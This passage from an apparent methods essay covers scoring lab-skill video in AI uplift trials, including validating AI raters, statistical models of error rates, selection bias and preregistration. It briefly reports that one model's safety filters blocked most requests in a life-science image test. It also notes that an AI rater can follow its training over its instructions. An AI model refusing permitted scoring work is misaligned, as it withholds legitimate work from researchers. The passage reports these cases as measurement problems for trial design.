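To measure the rates, organisers need clips that human raters have scored without seeing the model's output. They should draw these clips at random from the trial, because a model may do better on staged errors or in the laboratory where its developers wrote the instructions. Skowronek and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested their system only in their own laboratory. Staff should use pilot film to write and adjust the model's instructions, and keep the trial clips hidden until the instructions are final. Public datasets cannot replace these clips, because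 a newer model may have been trained on them. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for this reason.

Raters check about 40 steps in a dye row, counting each label, tip change, transfer and mix separately. Fifty rows from each arm would provide about 2,000 steps per arm, including about 100 errors if 5% are faulty. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, this sample would give specificity to within about 1.3 percentage points, but sensitivity only to within about 6. The true margins would be wider because one person's errors tend to resemble each other. The human-scored rows could also serve as validation clips, but a model that will score other tasks also needs clips of those tasks.

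Human raters disagree with each other, so it is unreasonable to expect a model to match them perfectly. Organisers can compare the model's agreement with each rater to the raters' agreement with each other. They should do this for every type of error, and check whether the model answers "cannot see" when a hand hides the tube. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases where they were wrong.

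Even a model that is accurate on average can bias the trial if its error rates differ between arms. In the earlier example, the AI arm made half as many errors as the internet arm. Suppose the model's specificity is 90% in the internet arm but 85% in the AI arm, perhaps because participants hold phones over the tubes or use a valid method that chatbots recommend and the model doesn't recognise. The AI arm would then have 1,875 flags (450 correct and 1,425 false) and the internet arm 1,800, so the AI arm would appear slightly worse. Organisers therefore have to measure sensitivity and specificity separately in each arm. They should also give the model the same edited film as the blinded human raters.

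**The model version should stay fixed.** Companies change and withdraw models, sometimes at short notice. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If this happened halfway through a trial's scoring, two different models would have scored the film under one name. A model with downloadable weights avoids the problem, because the organisers can keep a copy. Ozsoy and colleagues ran theirs on four graphics processors, and a laboratory with a similar setup could also keep sensitive film on its own computers. The instructions, frame rate and other settings need to stay fixed as well. If the organisers must change any of these, they should rescore all the film.

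A frozen model can still give different answers to the same video. Ozsoy and colleagues ran their model several times and used the share of runs that flagged an error as a measure of confidence, after asking the model for a confidence score had worked poorly. But repetition doesn't remove every mistake. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

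Some models may refuse to score the video. Claude Fable 5's safety filters blocked most requests in *VIALS* (2026), a test of how well models interpret images from the life sciences. Organisers should send any blocked clip to a human rater, because counting it as error-free would favour whichever trial arm had more blocked clips.

**The rater should not come from a model family that assisted participants.** Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells participants that one pipette tip is enough for the whole row. A rater built on the same model may make the same mistake and accept the reused tips, so the scores would miss the AI arm's most characteristic error. Giving the rater the expert protocol reduces this risk, but a model sometimes follows what it learned in training over its instructions. If participants may use several companies' models, as in the Active Site trial, the organisers have to exclude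 all of those families.

The same concern applies to a system that both guides people and scores them. LabOS runs on smart glasses and flashes a warning if the wearer reaches for the wrong tube, according to Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*. In a trial, that warning would be part of the AI assistance. The rater should score recordings afterwards, so that it can't affect what participants do.

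An AI rater's mistakes can be correlated with the assistant's even when the two models come from different families. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, from three companies, failed the same variant, although most had little trouble with the other three variants. Two models that agree about a clip may therefore both be wrong, and such errors can be detected only in the clips that humans also scored.

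## From coded video to a trial result

Whether people or an AI model code the video, the organisers get a list of errors for each participant and must use these lists to compare the arms. Comparing total errors penalises participants who get further. A participant who completes 20 steps with 5 errors has made more errors than one who completes 10 steps with 3, but has a lower error rate (0.25 per step against 0.30). Boal and colleagues had the same concern about surgery, because a difficult tumour can make an operation longer and leave more time for errors.

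Dividing errors by time creates a different distortion. If two participants each make 5 errors in a dye row, but one takes 20 minutes instead of 10 because they pause to read a chatbot's answers, that participant has half as many errors per minute for the same handwork. A better denominator is the number of opportunities to make a given error. For example, the dye row calls for a fresh tip at ten points, so it has ten opportunities to reuse a tip. If a hand hides two of those points, the rater should count eight, because counting ten would treat the hidden tip changes as correct.

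### A model for error rates

A standard way to compare rates is a count model:

log E(errors) = a + b × arm + log(opportunities)

E(errors) is the number of errors expected from a participant, and "arm" is 0 for the internet arm and 1 for the AI arm. Without the logarithms, the model becomes

E(errors) = opportunities × exp(a) × exp(b × arm)

So exp(a) is the error rate per opportunity in the internet arm, and exp(b) is the AI arm's rate divided by the internet arm's (the rate ratio). Suppose participants in the internet arm make 300 errors in 1,500 opportunities and those in the AI arm make 288 in 1,800. The rates are 0.20 and 0.16, so exp(b) is 0.80. The AI arm's error rate is 20% lower, although its raw count is only 4% lower.

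The model assumes that twice as many opportunities produce twice as many errors, which is wrong if the extra opportunities are harder. Suppose novices in both arms make errors at 10% of easy opportunities and 40% of hard ones. The internet arm has 1,000 easy and 200 hard opportunities and makes 180 errors, a rate of 0.15. The AI arm gets further, so it has 1,000 easy and 600 hard opportunities and makes 340 errors, a rate of 0.21. The rate ratio is 1.42, even though novices in both arms are equally error-prone at each level of difficulty. Adding the type of step to the model removes this distortion. Schwab and colleagues made a similar adjustment in their trial of 3D screens, because surgeons averaged 0.75 errors in the easiest grade of gallbladder removal and 1.78 in the hardest.

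The simplest count model, Poisson regression, also assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Real counts usually vary more because some people are much more careful than others. Curtis, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *2D versus 3D laparoscopic total mesorectal excision*, planned a trial using earlier operations that averaged 17 errors with a standard deviation of 7.02. The variance was about 49, nearly three times the mean, so a Poisson model would have given confidence intervals only about 60% as wide as they should be. A negative binomial model avoids this by estimating the extra variation from the data.

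Dye rows made by the same person resemble each other, so treating eight of them as the work of eight people would exaggerate the certainty of the result. A random effect, a term for each participant's own tendency to make errors, accounts for this resemblance. But the number of attempts also depends on how well people do. Suppose one participant errs at 10% of opportunities and passes after two rows, while another errs at 30% and needs ten. Their average rate is 20%, but pooling all twelve rows gives 27%, because the weaker participant made ten of them. If AI helped good participants pass sooner, the pooled data would contain fewer of the AI arm's best rows. Scoring only the two scheduled rows that every participant makes prevents this.

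### When AI changes who reaches a step

A participant who never starts a task has no opportunities, so the model excludes them. Random assignment makes the arms alike at the start, but if AI affects who gets as far as the pipetting, the people who pipette in one arm are no longer comparable with those in the other, and none of the adjustments above can fix that.

Suppose participants have to choose the right materials before they can pipette. Each arm has 40 people with steady hands, who make errors at 10% of opportunities, and 60 with shaky hands, who make errors at 30%. Without AI, only the steady people choose correctly. With AI, 40 of the shaky people also choose correctly, but AI doesn't make their hands steadier.

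| | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Steady people who reach the pipetting | 40 | 40 |
| Shaky people who reach the pipetting | 0 | 40 |
| People who never reach it | 60 | 20 |
| Error rate among those who reach it | 10% | 20% |

AI can appear to double the error rate when it only helped more people reach the bench. The Active Site trial could have this problem, since the AI arm was ahead on 21 of its 22 steps. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that participants chose which tasks to attempt and had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production, so differences on a single task may partly reflect who attempted it.

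Filming a short pipetting test before assigning participants to arms would help, because the organisers could then adjust for how steady people were at the start. But they couldn't adjust for differences the test doesn't measure, such as whether someone who is steady for five minutes becomes careless by the third hour.

### Keeping everyone in the comparison

The most direct remedy, which Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, is to divide the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. If all 100 people in each arm of the example received the right materials and pipetted, both arms would have an error rate of 22%, and the false difference would disappear. However, the result would measure only how well people pipette once someone has solved the earlier problems for them. Handing over the right materials also reveals what they are, so staff should do it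 only after participants have finished their own attempts.

Organisers could instead score a fixed early window, such as everyone's first dye row, before most people drop out. This matters in a long trial. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions to count as having completed it. But the window has to contain the same work for everyone. If organisers scored the first hour of an open-ended task, some participants would spend it pipetting and others reading, and the selection problem would return. An early window also misses whatever people learn later.

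A ranked endpoint keeps everyone in the comparison without changing the task. The organisers rank participants by the furthest step they reached and use error rates only to separate people who reached the same step. They then compare every participant in the AI arm with every participant in the internet arm, which gives 10,000 pairs in the example. If steady people always rank above shaky ones who reached the same step, and people of the same kind tie, the AI participant ranks higher in 4,800 pairs, lower in 2,400 and equal in 2,800. The AI participant therefore ranks higher twice as often as lower, although the error rate among those who pipetted was twice as high in the AI arm.

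This ranking places someone who reaches the last step with twenty errors above someone who stops one step earlier with none. That suits a trial of how far novices can get, but not a trial of whether AI improves their handling. The ranking also can't show whether a win came from further progress or fewer errors, so organisers should report the two separately. Hong and colleagues' model of the furthest step reached is the nearest published equivalent, but it doesn't account for errors. It also assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step of a task by the same factor, which would be wrong if AI helped people start molecular cloning but not finish it.

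If a trial has already ended without any of these safeguards, organisers can still calculate upper and lower limits for the rate ratio. In the example, 40 people in the internet arm reached the pipetting, and their error rate was 10%. If AI never holds anyone back, about 40 of the 80 who reached it in the AI arm would have done so without AI, but nobody knows which ones. Their error rate was 10% if they were the 40 who made the fewest errors, and 30% if they were the 40 who made the most. The rate ratio for people who would reach the pipetting in either arm is therefore between 1 and 3. This range is wide enough that it is better to prevent the problem when designing the trial.

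### Whether better scores predict better results

The best-known evidence comes from weight-loss surgery. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013), 20 surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who had operated. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers compared these averages with registry data on 10,343 patients, adjusting for how ill the patients were.

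| Outcome | Bottom quarter of surgeons | Top quarter of surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Repeat operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

These are large differences for a rating based on a single video. But each quarter contains only five surgeons, who may have differed in other ways, such as how they chose their technique or cared for patients afterwards. A letter in reply, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), cautions that gastric bypass is a fairly standard operation and that the result may not hold where surgeons' approaches vary more. Approaches also vary in uplift trials that let participants choose their own method.

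Later results are mixed, although eleven of the twelve studies in Grüter and colleagues' review count as positive. A study of 17 surgeons who removed part of the bowel found complications in 15.5% of patients whose surgeons had skill ratings in the top quarter, and in 20.6% of patients whose surgeons were in the bottom quarter. A study of 3,631 gastric bypass patients found no link between skill ratings and weight loss, recovery from related illnesses or satisfaction. Another study compared eight outcomes in 37,074 patients and found a significant difference only in leaks. In a study of sleeve gastrectomy, an operation that removes part of the stomach, higher ratings for some steps were associated with less bleeding but more leaks.

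*Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* found that skill ratings had no significant effect on overall complications, although patients of the top-rated surgeons had fewer obstructions, haemorrhages and repeat operations. About 83% of the top-rated surgeons reinforced the staple line and checked the result with an internal camera, while none of the bottom quarter did either. The top-rated surgeons also operated on about three times as many patients a year as the bottom quarter. Any of these differences could explain the better results without a difference in technical skill.

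*Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, a study of kidney operations in Michigan, found more positive results, with higher skill associated with lower rates of heavy bleeding, cancer at the edge of the removed tissue, and readmission. The paper acknowledges that ratings of some steps predicted outcomes those steps were unlikely to have caused, and suggests that the ratings reflect a surgeon's overall skill.

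Global ratings may predict results better than error counts do. In the study of 61 stomach operations, GERT error counts did not predict complications, but the odds of a major complication were 6.5 times as high when the score on OSATS, a global rating, was 29 or less out of 35 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 26.3). This is weak evidence for preferring one kind of score, because only one reviewer scored the videos and the interval is very wide.

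The laboratory evidence is much thinner. At Los Alamos, seven people finished all three days, and five of them produced samples that passed the final test. With so few people, the true share of finishers with a good sample could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. The two whose samples failed were participant 5, in the internet group, who had passed all three days on the second attempt, and participant 9, in the ChatGPT group, who had passed them all on the first. The laboratory tested no samples from the three people who never got through all three days, so the data can't show whether passing the days improved the chance of a good sample.

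These two cases are a reason for caution about any intermediate measure, because work can meet every visible standard along the way and still yield the wrong product. They do not show a failure of video scoring, since the daily passes depended mainly on overnight growth rather than on ratings of the participants' work.

### Good for diagnosis, weak as a proxy

An accurate process score can still be a poor substitute for the result. Suppose a task succeeds only if ten steps all go right. Novices fail each of the first nine steps 10% of the time. They fail the tenth 95% of the time, because few of them have the knowledge it requires. The success rate is 0.9⁹ × 0.05, or 1.9%. If AI halves the failure rate at each of the nine easier steps, the average number of errors falls by about a quarter, from 1.85 to 1.40, but the success rate rises only to 3.2%.

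The error codes in this example are very useful for diagnosis because they identify the step that still stops almost everyone. But reporting that AI had cut errors by a quarter would suggest that novices had gained much more capability than they had. The wrong combinations of materials that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the cloning notebooks were a similar obstacle, because careful pipetting could not make up for them.

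Evidence that ratings predict complications does not solve this problem, because surgeons with high ratings probably acquired smooth movements, good judgement and sound technique together over years of practice, so any one of these is a sign of the others. A chatbot could teach a novice only to lay out the tubes neatly and press the plunger slowly, which would raise the score without the abilities that usually accompany it. To justify using the score as a proxy, researchers would have to show that when AI changes the score, the result changes too.

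Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. They consider an outcome measure a threat to construct validity if it captures only some of the pathways relevant to a decision. A bench-handling score has this weakness if the decision concerns what novices can produce, because that also depends on planning and choosing materials.

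Curtis and colleagues' trial shows that two groups can have similar process scores but different results. They randomly assigned 88 patients with rectal cancer to surgery with a 2D or 3D screen. The primary endpoint was the number of errors seen on video, and the median was 18 with 2D and 17 with 3D. But pathologists who did not know which screen the surgeon had used judged that the tissue had been removed in the best plane in 77% of 2D operations and 94% of 3D ones. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Even so, Curtis and colleagues recommend that future trials focus on the quality of the removed tissue.

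### What to register beforehand

Coded video gives organisers many ways to obtain a favourable result. They can change the weights, drop a category of error or choose different clips. Registering the plan publicly before the trial limits this freedom. An entry for the dye row might look like this:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Reference protocol | The nine steps and their tolerances, a separate list for making tubes straight from the stock, and a blinded panel to judge other methods |
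| Codes | The ten error modes, the counting rules, the severity levels and "cannot see" |
| Primary score | Unweighted errors per visible opportunity, compared as a rate ratio with a two-sided test |
| Sampling | Two scheduled rows from every participant, one in the first week and one in the last |
| Raters | Two blinded raters for every film, and a third to settle disagreements |
| Missing film | Reasons reported by arm, and the analysis repeated under worst-case assumptions |
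| Smallest difference that matters | A rate ratio of 0.70, or 1.43 in the other direction |

The test should be two-sided because AI could increase errors as well as reduce them. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends setting a minimum for agreement between raters, such as an ICC above 0.70. The registration should also include a plan for what to do if the raters fall short, such as retraining them and rescoring everything. For new claims about AI's effects, the paper recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. With the stricter threshold, a trial with perfect measurement would need about 107 people per arm instead of 63 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Rating error would raise both numbers.

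Hong and colleagues replaced their registered test because too few people succeeded for it to be suitable, and they did so before learning who was in which arm. *Principles and Guidelines* advises against changing a measure during a study, but says that researchers who must do so should report both the original and the revised analysis.

A trial needs a rule for missing films because the worst work may be the most likely to go missing. Curtis and colleagues could analyse only 77 films from 88 patients, partly because they excluded four operations in which the surgeon had to abandon the keyhole method. Suppose an uplift trial should have 100 films from each arm but is missing ten from the AI arm and two from the internet arm. Of the remaining films, 54 of 90 (60%) in the AI arm and 49 of 98 (50%) in the internet arm show an error-free row. If all ten missing AI films contained errors and both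 missing internet films were error-free, the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 3. If a participant did no bench work, no film is missing, and the organisers should record the lack of progress as an outcome.

The smallest difference that matters is the hardest item to choose. Curtis and colleagues chose a fall from 17 errors to 12, based on how surgeons had performed when completing a national training programme. This threshold made their null result informative, because the confidence interval for the 3D arm's median, 16 to 19 errors, excluded 12. Organisers of laboratory trials have no such benchmark, but they could use a pilot to estimate how far the error rate must fall before noticeably more rows pass the assay, then register that difference.

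### Secondary for now

For now, video scores work best as secondary endpoints, which add to the main result, or as explanatory endpoints, which help account for it. No laboratory score has a demonstrated link to success at the task, and selection or missing video can bias the comparison between arms. If the assay is the primary endpoint, a flaw in the video score weakens the explanation but does not affect the main result.

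Making video scores the primary outcome can still be argued for, because errors are common and finished products are rare. Curtis and colleagues calculated that 62 patients would be enough to detect a 30% fall in errors. A trial would need about 320 people in each arm to detect a doubling of the success rate in the Active Site trial's internet arm, from 6.6% to 13.2%. Novices may vary more than specialist surgeons, which would raise the number needed for a video score, but that number would probably still be much smaller than the number needed for a success rate.

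Whether a video score can be the primary outcome depends on what the trial is meant to test. If it is meant to test only whether AI improves handling, the score does not have to predict anything else. The trial would need a task that everyone attempts, raters who agree when scoring new film, and evidence that the score separates technicians from novices without rewarding confidence or the use of AI. If the trial is meant to test whether AI makes novices more capable of finishing the work, organisers would also need evidence from several trials, each measuring both the score and the assay, that the difference between arms in the score reliably predicts the difference in the assay.
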